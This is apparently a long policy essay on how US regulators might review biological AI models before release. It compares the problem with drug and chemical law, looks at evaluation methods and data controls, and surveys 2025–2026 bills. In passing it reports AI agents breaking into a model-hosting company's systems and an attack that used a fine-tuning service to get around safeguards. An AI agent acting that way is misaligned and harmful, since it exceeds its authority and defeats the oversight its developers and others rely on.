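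Open-source developers also object that an agency might approve only hosted access, which would end their way of working. This would hurt biology more than other fields, since most of its models are open. The narrow triggers in the *Science* proposal answer much of this objection because very few models would meet them. They don't help a group whose model does meet one, and that group has a real grievance if the evidence against its model is weak.

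The essay's legal objection is that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech resembles an unconstitutional prior restraint. The objection seems weaker for a model that outputs protein sequences than for a chatbot, though a scientist who publishes code could still claim First Amendment protection. The AI Now Institute suggests that requiring approval before sale may be legally safer than requiring it before marketing. That would work for companies, but a university gives its model weights away, so a rule for biological models would also have to cover free release.

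The essay instead supports voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to concrete threats. *Certified Safe* answers that disclosure alone does not force firms to change their conduct, and that lawsuits cannot deter a firm from risking harm far greater than it could pay for. Both replies are stronger for biology, because a university could not compensate the victims of a pandemic, and the protein designers' voluntary commitments let each signatory decide whether to evaluate a model. The essay accepts, however, that people who defend computer networks should get powerful new models early. This is a form of staged access, and the same argument would apply to vaccine developers and the companies that screen DNA orders.

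### Why weights cannot be recalled

Regulators can tolerate some mistakes with drugs because they can reverse an approval. When the FDA withdraws a drug, the maker stops producing it and pharmacies stop selling it. Doctors can also refuse to prescribe it and insurers can refuse to cover it, sometimes before the agency acts. With no new production, the remaining supply shrinks as patients use up any tablets the recall missed or the tablets expire.

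A restriction on a chemical works more slowly, because some of the chemical may already be in soil or water, where it can remain for years. But factories need raw materials, equipment and customers, so the EPA can find the main producers and order them to stop. A ban therefore prevents most further production.

Withdrawing a model after release is less effective than withdrawing a drug, because anyone with a copy of the weights can make more. Suppose that the university group posts the example model, people download it at the expected rate of 5,000 a year, and an agency orders its removal after one month. By then, people will have downloaded about 417 copies. If 99 percent of them delete their copies, about four will remain, and any one of those could be used to replace all the others.

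*Certified Safe* proposes giving its agency the power to recall models, and compares this to the FAA's grounding of Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024. The comparison holds when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because switching them off ends access for everyone, but the developer cannot do the same to copies on other people's computers.

An order to remove open weights would still have some effect. Websites would take down the file, law-abiding companies would stop using it, and a casual user might give up. The order would be less effective for biological models than for the largest open language models, which need many expensive processors to run. Users often rent those processors from a cloud company, which could refuse them. The example model can run offline on a single processor.

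Screening DNA orders offers one more chance to prevent harm after a biological model is released. No similar check exists when someone uses a language model to write fraudulent emails. But a capable attacker might get around the screening, so it is a second line of defense and doesn't replace review before release.

### What staged access changes

Staged access extends the idea of test marketing. The developer first opens a hosted service to vetted users, then admits more users, and only later releases the weights. An agency can accept weaker evidence for the early steps, because it can reverse them, and apply its strictest review to the release of the weights.

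The early steps also produce evidence. Suppose that a model which has passed its tests still has a 1 percent chance of a dangerous ability that the evaluators missed. If six months of hosted use would reveal such an ability 60 percent of the time, the chance that the model has one and nobody has noticed falls to

0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4 percent.

The benefit depends on who the users are. Fifty plant scientists might use the model every day and never ask it anything that an attacker would ask. The agency should include some users whose job is to look for misuse and let them try fine-tuning the model under supervision.

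Staged access probably works better for biological models than for language models in one respect, because a hosting service can realistically check the identity and purpose of the few hundred scientists who may use a specialized biological model. A language model may have millions of users with widely varying requests. Paying for the service is harder for academic groups, but Congress could fund a shared one to host their models during review, which would cost less than having each university build its own.

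Hosting does not make a model completely safe. *Certified Safe* cites a finding by RAND, a policy institute, that current security may not stop the best-equipped thieves from stealing weights. It also cites an attack that used a company's customer fine-tuning service to get around the company's safeguards. A developer that hosts a model trained on sensitive data should therefore turn off fine-tuning for ordinary users and limit how many staff can access the weights.

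Posting the weights is still irreversible after two years of hosting. If hosted use has revealed nothing alarming, the agency will have better evidence for its decision, but it should still ask what people could do with the weights once nobody can monitor them. Some models might never pass, but the developer could keep offering them through the service, and most scientists would still be able to use them.

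## What tests of biological models can show a reviewer, 2024 to 2026

Drug approval and chemical review both depend on tests that regulators and companies accept, such as controlled trials for drugs and the Ames test for chemicals. Biological AI models have no accepted equivalent. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues reported in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025) that nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Researchers have since produced several tests, but how well the results predict real harm is mostly unknown.

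The comparisons below with drug and chemical tests are extrapolations, and the figures for the example model are invented.

### Which capabilities to test first

Pannu and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the *Science* proposal, based their list on American policy on dual-use biological research, which had already named seven kinds of work that call for a risk assessment. An early version of their article, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), matches each kind with abilities an AI model might develop. Broadly, the seven are making a pathogen or toxin more harmful, weakening immunity, defeating treatment or detection, helping an agent survive or spread, changing which hosts it infects, making a population more susceptible, and recreating an extinct agent.

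The final article gives priority to abilities that could contribute to a pandemic in people, animals or plants. Toxins and pathogens that do not spread can kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice focuses more on smaller, more common accidents. Their order makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but an agency that followed it would have to disclose that it had not tested cleared models for toxin-related abilities.

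Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to test models for abilities, such as helping an agent spread, whatever the pathogen. Governments have often regulated biology through lists of named organisms, which are easy to follow but miss anything new and can give false reassurance. Abilities are harder for a regulator to write into a rule. An inspector can check whether a freezer contains a listed virus, but "helps an agent spread" has no obvious cut-off. The 2024 version acknowledges that it is hard to quantify how much help is too much. Pannu and colleagues ask for thresholds set in advance and tied to specific safety measures, but do not propose any.

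Most of the abilities on the list had yet to be realized in 2025. Of the article's examples, only one, on immune evasion, had been fully realized and scientifically validated. A test that almost no model triggered would still be useful, because it would show that most developers have nothing to worry about.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that software can score. A typical task for a biological model is to predict how a mutation affects a protein. The biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2 used ProteinGym, an existing benchmark of this kind. The model did poorly on tasks about viruses that infect humans, as its developers intended when they left such viruses out of the training data.

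*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a more specialized framework, because nothing comparable existed for these models. It measures how well a model handles sequences from harmful domains and predicts mutation effects and virulence.

Like the Ames test, benchmarks are quick and cheap, and they can warn of a danger but not prove it. Scientists can calculate the Ames test's error rates by comparing its results with cancer in animals, but they can't calculate a benchmark's error rates this way because nobody has a set of biological models that caused harm and a set that did not.

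Chan and colleagues warn that a model may score well because the test items resemble its training data, or because a simple feature such as sequence length reveals the answer. Either would produce a false positive. A false negative can occur if the benchmark leaves out the ability that matters, or if the evaluators use the model badly.

Suppose the example model has to say which of two mutations does more damage to a harmless bacterial enzyme. It gets 70 percent of 400 pairs right, when guessing would get 50 percent. That looks impressive until someone tries a crude rule based only on the enzyme's composition and gets 66 percent. If the two results are independent, the gap of 4 percentage points has a standard error of

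√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 400 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points.

The gap between the model and the crude rule is barely larger than its standard error, so the test has not shown that the model captures more biology than the rule does. A regulator should therefore ask for a simple baseline with every score. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, also recommends precisely specified human baselines, which show how much a model adds to what people can already do. A human baseline serves much the same purpose as the control group in a drug trial.

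Safety tests borrowed from chatbots are of little use for biological models. A common one checks whether the chatbot refuses a harmful request, but a model that reads and writes sequences cannot detect what the user intends. *Benchmarking Biosafety in Generative Protein Design* describes a pilot test that gave the protein-design model RFdiffusion benign, ambiguous and malicious specifications. The model refused none of them, and the plausibility scores of its designs did not vary with the level of hazard, so a reviewer could not have used those scores to tell the three groups apart.

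Language models have been tested far more than biological models, and the results are still hard to interpret. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals, describes existing biosecurity benchmarks as often small or narrow, and says most do not separate catastrophic risks from ordinary dual-use research. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing evaluations make the danger plausible but are not strong evidence that a language model could enable an amateur to develop a bioweapon. The tests for biological models are newer and less extensive, so a regulator should not expect more from them.

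### Harmless laboratory work

Making a designed protein or genome is the surest way to find out whether it works. For designs that might be dangerous, the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which use harmless stand-ins, as the *Science* proposal suggested.

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues applied this idea to protein design in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. An earlier computer-only study had suggested that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that DNA suppliers' screening software might miss them. That software has since improved, but the severity of the original problem remained unclear because nobody had tested in a laboratory whether the redesigned proteins worked. A regulator relying on the computer study alone would have known of a possible hazard but very little about its size.

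Laboratory proxies resemble animal studies, since both use a result in one organism to predict the result in another. A proxy can overstate or understate a model's ability to do harm. The example model was trained on viruses that infect bacteria but not on those that infect humans, so a task with bacterial viruses would probably overstate its ability to do harm. The company's version, fine-tuned on restricted data about human viruses, might do no better than the original on the same task, in which case the result would not reveal the reason for concern. An agency would need to choose a proxy close to each model's training data rather than use one task for every model.

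Sample size matters too. In the bacteriophage work with the Evo models, 16 of 285 synthesized designs produced viable phages, according to Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post that asks for more experiments of this sort. That is a success rate of 5.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.5 to 8.9 percent. A small laboratory that could afford to make only 20 designs from an equally capable model would have a

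(1 − 0.056)^20 ≈ 32 percent

chance of seeing no success at all. It would need 52 designs to bring that chance below 5 percent. If the agency accepts a negative result from a developer, it should first check how many designs the laboratory made.

### Expert judgment

Experts can consider things that no fixed test covers, such as whether a model removes the hardest step in a process or one that a competent student could already do. Kelsey used this kind of judgment when she asked about thalidomide in pregnancy. But the doctors' reports in Merrell's application were expert opinion too. Drug law has required controlled studies since 1962, so expert review of a model alone would not meet the standard for drugs.

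Experts who have to imagine how a stranger might misuse a model are likely to produce false positives, because almost any useful model could contribute something to a bad plan. They can also miss abilities they have never seen. Pannu and colleagues prefer automated tasks to methods that rely heavily on human judgment, because different evaluators can repeat the tasks. Reviewers are also scarce. Aharony says few people have the skills, and that most who do are still in academic training or earn large salaries in industry.

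An agency can at least measure how consistent its experts are. Suppose two panels independently review the same 100 models, and each flags 20. They flag 10 of the same models and both clear 70, so they agree on 80 percent. If the panels had flagged models at random, they would have agreed on 68 percent (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, adjusts for this:

(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

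A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.38 is poor. If one panel flagged a model and the other cleared it, the developer would have good grounds for an appeal. Expert review is more useful for deciding what to ask a developer than for deciding whether the developer passes.

### Audits of training data

An audit of training data shows what went into the model, but the reviewer has to infer what the model can do. The EPA makes a similar inference when it predicts a chemical's unmeasured properties from data on similar chemicals.

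Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left viral data out of training. Later fine-tuning can undo such exclusions, so a clean audit applies only to the version the agency examined.

A data audit can give a false positive when a model was trained on sensitive data but learned little from it. False negatives are also possible, because all life shares some ancestry and a model can learn something about viruses from data on other organisms. Aharony lists the extent of this transfer among the main open questions. If it is extensive, a data audit will miss much of the risk.

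An audit of a model's training data is probably the best first filter. It is cheap, creates no dangerous material, and would flag few models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of models released since September 2024, found training-data details for 1,009 of them. Only 38, or about 4 percent, used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Other databases also contain viral sequences, so the share trained on some viral data is higher, but an audit could still let a reviewer quickly clear a large proportion of models.

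### Surveys that score many tools

That survey also shows how little evidence developers now produce. Of 1,196 models, 2.5 percent had a documented risk assessment and 2.3 percent reported an evaluation of a risky ability. Large general-purpose language models accounted for 68 percent of those evaluations. This leaves about

1,196 × 0.023 × 0.32 ≈ 9

models of other kinds whose developers reported testing for danger before release. The true number may be somewhat higher, because software extracted most of the data from published papers, and a developer could run a test without mentioning it. Epoch AI also had to leave out papers that it could not get without paying for them individually.

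The survey found open weights for only 23 percent of models, although 58 percent came with code to run them. Epoch AI's earlier survey had found open weights for the vast majority. The new survey covers many more small and little-known models, which probably explains much of the difference. Models whose weights are never posted do not need the strictest review, so an agency might have fewer models to review that strictly than the earlier figures suggested.

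RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, went further and scored tools for risk. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, presented the method at a webinar. Analysts defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering to experimental design, and found 1,131 tools. (The figure of 1,107 that Chan and colleagues cite may come from a different version of the count.) They then chose 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment and combined each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability into one score:

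| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The 23 percent figure does not apply to biological tools in general, because the analysts deliberately selected advanced ones. The often-quoted finding that 61.5 percent of the dangerous tools are fully open source is based on 8 of 13 tools. Chan and colleagues also report that, in the index, a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how easy it was to obtain, so developers do not seem to have been holding back the riskier tools.

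An index like this helps decide what to examine first, much as the EPA sorts chemicals before a full review. Nobody ran the 57 tools through a common set of experiments. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the finalists, which makes the scores hard for outsiders to check. Aharony makes a similar criticism of catalogues in general. They can record a model's size and whether its weights are available, but not necessarily what the model enables, and larger biological models do not consistently outperform smaller ones.

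RAND seems to accept these limits. It is building a public website to keep the index up to date and a calculator that lets developers estimate their own model's risk, according to its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. RAND says the calculator will not be a safety certificate. An agency could use such a tool to help developers fill in a notice, but it should not accept the result as proof of safety.

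### When several models are linked

All of this evidence comes from testing one model at a time. Hopkins argues that one evaluation is often enough for a language model, but not for a biological model whose output becomes harmful only after a second model has improved it. Each model could pass its own test even if the two together produce harmful output.

AI agents can now plan research and call specialized tools to carry it out, so users no longer need to connect the tools by hand. Chan and colleagues describe agents that did this for gene editing and protein design. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, treats such agents' use of biological tools as a separate risk. It focuses on tools that help with design and experiments and leaves out many that only classify data or check quality. Harvard's Belfer Center defines the risk more broadly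 still, as coming from the combination of AI models, biological datasets and manufacturing.

An agency could not test every combination. The 57 tools in the RAND index alone form

57 × 56 ÷ 2 = 1,596 pairs,

and the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey form more than 700,000. Drug interactions present a similar difficulty, and drug makers handle it by testing a new medicine against a short list of enzymes and common drugs. Evaluators of biological models could likewise test each new model with about ten widely used tools and one capable agent. They would miss unusual combinations, but they would cover what most users are likely to try.

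Passing a review is also a less durable result when models can be used together. A model that is harmless in 2026 could become more dangerous in 2028, through no fault of its developer, because somebody else releases a tool that complements it. An agency can reopen the review of a hosted model, but if the weights are open, it can only take the older model into account when it reviews the newer one. This could be unfair to the second developer, who might have to restrict a model that would have been acceptable on its own.

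### What a reviewer can know at each stage

Assessing a model before development, as Hopkins suggests, would avoid some of the hazards of testing a finished one. The difficulty is that the kinds of evidence arrive at different times:

| Stage | Evidence available | What the agency can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data audit, expert judgment | The training data and security |
| After training | Benchmarks and laboratory proxies as well | The form of release |
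| During hosted access | Records of use as well | Who has access |
| After open release | Outside tests and incident reports as well | Very little |

The agency has the most influence before training, when it also has the least evidence. If the company in the example described its restricted viral data at that stage, a reviewer could ask it to remove part of the data or keep the model on a secure server, but would have no model to test. By the time the university group applies to post its weights, the reviewer can have benchmark and laboratory results, but the training money is spent and the group will resist any change.

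Early review is therefore most useful for models trained on sensitive data, because a reviewer can learn from the audit alone. For other models, a reviewer would learn little from a plan and could wait for the finished model. The two-part notice suggested earlier fits this approach.

### Controlling the data instead

If sensitive data are the best available sign of risk, a government could control the data and leave most models alone. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference that marked 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The 2026 proposal by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues sets out how controls might work. It sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, which have no connection with the similarly named safety levels for laboratories:

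| Level | Data, in general terms | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with logs |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Altered viruses with greater pandemic potential | Advance screening |

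For the top two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they can run their code on the data but can't take the data away. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. The operator would check results before releasing them, and would bar anyone from exporting the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. It could also require safety evaluations before a developer takes a model out. The data rule would then serve as a pre-release review for the models that cause most concern.

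A new, independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and a committee would check each classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal its decision to a neutral body. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want the deadline and the right of appeal because committees at the National Institutes of Health sometimes take months to decide on access to genetic data, and their refusals are hard to challenge. The proposal does not specify how many days a committee should have or what happens if it misses the deadline. The EPA's 90-day limit has shown that a legal deadline guarantees very little without enough staff.

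The rules would apply to all scientists, regardless of who funds their work. They would stop applying to a pathogen if it caused a major outbreak, because sharing data quickly would then save lives.

Controlling access to data has a practical advantage over reviewing models, because producing good data on how viruses behave takes laboratories, money and expertise, while fine-tuning a model takes a processor and a few days. If the company's restricted data were new, they would fall into at least level 3, and the company would have to train its version in a secure environment even if it never planned to release the model. The university's open weights would also be less worrying if few people could get the data needed to make them dangerous. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that likewise recommends protecting datasets and tools. NTI, a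 nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiered access to the tools.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not restrict data that are already public. It also assumes that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain a particular ability. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will reproduce, without the experimental measurements that the upper levels protect. If larger models learn to do this well, the levels will need to be revised. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, since data cross borders as easily as model weights do.

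Controlling data complements model review well, and for private work like the company's it may be the only practical check. It cannot replace review entirely, because a model built on public data could still have capabilities that no one expected.

### A verdict or a notice?

Today's evidence can support a notice with follow-up questions, but not pass-or-fail approval for biological models in general. A pass mark needs a test that predicts harm and a threshold that experts accept, and biological models have neither. If the law required developers to prove safety, as drug approval does, the example model could not pass, because the group would have no accepted way to show that it was safe. If the agency instead had to prove danger with the same tests, almost every model would be approved.

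A reviewer can use even weak evidence to decide what to ask for next. Suppose the university group files a notice with its data audit and benchmark scores. If the model does better than expected on one set of tasks, the reviewer asks for a comparison with a simple baseline. If the model outperforms the baseline, the reviewer asks for a harmless laboratory test with at least 52 designs. The group does not release the weights until it has answered these requests.

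For the few models trained on sensitive data, the agency would still have to give or refuse written approval. It should admit that its decision is based on the training data and expert judgment, and give reasons that the developer can challenge. Presenting it as the result of a scientific test would imply more certainty than anyone has.

The agency could move toward real pass marks by collecting paired results, much as the EPA and the EU once compared predictions about chemicals with laboratory tests. Suppose it gives 30 models the same benchmark and the same harmless laboratory task, and the results have a correlation of 0.6. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.79, and the benchmark would account for 36 percent of the variation in laboratory performance. That would justify using the benchmark to choose which models need laboratory work, but not to refuse a model's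 release.

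## Pre-release review of AI in United States policy, 2025 to 2026

By December 2026, the White House had a voluntary program for testing AI models before release. Members of Congress had proposed several bills that would make testing compulsory or let officials stop a dangerous model. The sponsors often cite biological weapons as a reason to act, but most of the bills determine which models to cover by computing power or company size, so they would usually not cover a small biological AI model. The comparisons below with chemical and drug law are extrapolations, as are the results for the example model.

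### A bill that requires testing but sets no pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that September, would create a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Deployment includes open-source release, so the bill would not exempt universities that release models for free, as a rule on sales would.

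Under the bill, the Energy Department would test each system with methods at least as strong as those that real attackers might use, and would give the developer a formal report on the risks. Developers would have to take part, but they could still release a system after an alarming report, so the bill lacks the veto that Carpenter considers essential to approval regulation. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licenses. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

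Collecting results before setting a standard suits biological models well, because nobody yet has a test that reliably predicts harm. However, the bill sets no deadline for individual reports and does not specify whether a developer may deploy a system while testing continues. The developer would have to wait if the department read "participate" to mean completing the tests, but could otherwise go ahead.

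According to Congress Docket, a website that summarizes bills, the duty would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department could propose a different definition by rule, but Congress would have to approve it. Unlike Executive Order 14110, the bill has no lower threshold for biological models, so it would miss nearly all of them. The compute trigger in the *Science* proposal would also miss nearly all of them.

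This produces an odd result when a company modifies another developer's model. Suppose the company in the example fine-tunes an open-weight chatbot, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, on its restricted viral data. The bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, so the company would probably have to join the program before releasing its version. If it fine-tuned the university's genome model on the same data, it would have no obligations to the department, even though a genome model is a more natural choice for working with viral data.

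Lowering the threshold for biological models would fix this, but the penalty would also need to change. One day's fine would be more than eight times what the example model cost to train, so a university's lawyers might reasonably advise the group never to release anything.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sits on the committee that received the bill, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered in committee, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

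### The voluntary program

By May 2026, CAISI was reviewing some new models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. That spring, the White House was worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could make complex cyberattacks easier. Kevin Hassett also compared AI review to drug approval that spring.

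An advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the administration to go further and withhold government contracts from companies whose models failed a review. Its proposal would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The threat of losing contracts would pressure a large technology company but not a university group, which sells nothing. The closest equivalent for universities would be a condition on research grants, which would not cover privately funded work.

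President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that kept testing voluntary. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, the order told agencies to design a framework in which developers may let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order gives agencies no power to require a license, preclearance or a permit. It therefore doesn't require developers to file with the government, as chemical companies have had to since 1976, or let agencies block a release, as the FDA can block a drug.

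The same day, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He wanted developers to be required to share models with dangerous capabilities, such as creating novel bioweapons, before release.

The administration finished the framework by August 3. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

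The order probably does not cover specialized biological models. It defines the models it covers through classified benchmarks, according to the consultancy ML Strategies, and much of the order concerns cybersecurity. If the benchmarks measure hacking skill, no model that reads and writes only DNA could meet them. The secrecy is also a problem because a group of twelve academics, unlike OpenAI, may have no government contacts to ask whether its model is covered.

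A different voluntary scheme might be more useful for biology. H.R. 9363, a bill before the House Science Committee (2026) in June, would let developers outside countries classed as foreign adversaries agree to a government evaluation of risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many academic groups might welcome this because they could not themselves pay for a trial with 60 teams. But a group that suspected its model was dangerous would have the least reason to volunteer, much as chemical companies had little reason to run tests that might count against them.

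### Bills based on the size of the developer

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several bills drew on the incident, but most apply to large companies.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they would have to publish risk assessments and hire an independent auditor certified by CAISI. The audit would be closer to a financial audit than to a product review, because the auditor would check whether the company has an adequate safety framework and follows it.

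The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, also relies on licensed outside auditors. Its requirements depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts spending on fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation as well as on training, which is a sensible way to stop companies from leaving out part of the cost. Counting these costs would make no difference to the university group, whose spending is tiny by comparison.

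One good reason to exempt small developers from rules like these is that an annual audit could cost more than their models did. But a biological model's danger has little to do with its developer's revenue. Revenue thresholds might not even cover a large drug company that trained such a model, because the company would first have to count as a frontier AI developer.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary of Health and Human Services has a similar emergency power over drugs that pose an imminent hazard. This power is useful when a model runs on its developer's servers, but it cannot replace review before open release.

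The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has the same limit. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require those companies to build the means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). No developer can build a reliable switch into weights that other people have already downloaded, because a user who can fine-tune the model can also remove the shutdown code.

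### Bills based on danger

A U.S. Senate bill that Senator Mark Warner's office posted online in July 2026 would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition also covers systems that combine several models.

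This wording fits biological models better than any compute or revenue threshold because it would cover a small model that was dangerous enough. It also addresses the testing problems that arise because users can add abilities through fine-tuning and can link models that are harmless separately. The wording would probably cover the company's version of the example model if testing confirmed the concern about its data. It might also cover the university's original, because the company can modify it in 12 days.

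The words "could be modified" are too broad, because a developer could turn almost any genome model into a dangerous one with enough further training. A law could limit the definition to modifications that need less than, for example, 10 percent of the original training compute. The company's fine-tuning needs only 0.5 percent, so the university's model would still be a candidate. A model trained only on plant genomes would not be a candidate if giving it the same abilities meant retraining it almost from scratch.

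The definition is also somewhat circular. Developers would need to test a model to find out whether it was covered, but they might not test it unless they already knew it was. The EPA had the same problem when it wanted tests of existing chemicals. Adding a simple trigger based on sensitive training data would solve most of the problem, since developers know what data they used without running any test.

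*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an outline from November, would also base the rules on how dangerous an AI system is. Federal agencies, including the health agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories, would have six months to agree on and publish a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. The scale is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens.

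Biosafety levels are a promising precedent because they depend on the organism and the work, so a small university laboratory that handles a dangerous virus needs the same containment as a large company. A similar scale for AI would put the company's fine-tuned version at a high level and the plant-genome model at the lowest. But the outline is mainly about the few powerful companies that now set their own safety rules, so its sponsors would have to extend it to academic biology.

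### The Senate negotiators' draft

In September, news emerged of a draft Senate bill that would let officials block the release of certain AI models they judged unsafe. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over the draft among John Thune (then the Senate majority leader), Ted Cruz (the chair of the Commerce Committee) and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would also require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company whose model was blocked could challenge the decision in federal court.

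Under the original chemicals law of 1976, if a company objected to an order, the EPA had to ask a court for an injunction or give up. The Senate draft would let the government block a model first and leave the company to sue. That would put more of the burden on the developer, though how much more depends on the evidence officials would need. Senators were still negotiating how much power to give officials. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts.

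Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. But the draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. On that reading, the government could block a chatbot that helped someone modify a virus but not a specialized model that designed the modification. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so they could still write a definition that covered both, starting with a phrase such as "the most advanced capabilities in biology".

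### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act was the bill closest to the chemical and drug laws. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10, about two months after Gottheimer announced it. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules for "covered foundation models" with the Pentagon, other officials and the National Security Agency, which has expertise in computer security from intercepting foreign communications and protecting the government's own.

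The developer of a covered model would have to give the NSA access to it, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* also reports.

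Deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government did not complete the review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway. The four systems compare as follows:

| | Chemical notice, 1976 | Chemical review since 2016 | Drug approval | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Burden of proof** | EPA had to find a possible risk or substantial exposure | EPA must make a finding, and can restrict a chemical because data are missing | Maker must prove safety and effectiveness | NSA recommends changes, which the developer must generally make |
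| **Deadline** | 90 days, plus up to 90 | 90 days, plus up to 90 | 180 days in the statute; 10-month target for standard drugs | 30 days, plus up to 30 |
| **Default rule** | Release | Wait | Wait | Release |
| **Secrecy** | Company marked what it wanted to keep secret | Company must give reasons for most claims | FDA keeps trade secrets but publishes reviews of drugs with new active ingredients | Developer's information goes to an intelligence agency |
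| **Research** | Exempt in small quantities | Exempt in small quantities | Human trials may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects | Review applies at release or deployment, so in-house work needs none |

The bill's process would resemble drug approval with conditions attached if the NSA finishes its review on time. If the NSA is late, the model could be released anyway, as new chemicals could under the 1976 chemicals law. Congress ended that rule for chemicals in 2016, and the bill would apply it to AI with a deadline a third as long.

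This default has one real advantage, since an agency cannot delay a model for years just by leaving it in a queue. Chemical companies would envy that. But a shortage of reviewers would then show up as releases that nobody had finished reviewing. Suppose the NSA received 6 models a month and could complete 4 reviews. The extension would absorb the shortfall for a short while. After that, the share of models that developers could release without a completed review would be

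1 − 4/6 = 33 percent.

If Congress then added 20 biological models a month, without more staff, the share would rise to

1 − 4/26 ≈ 85 percent.

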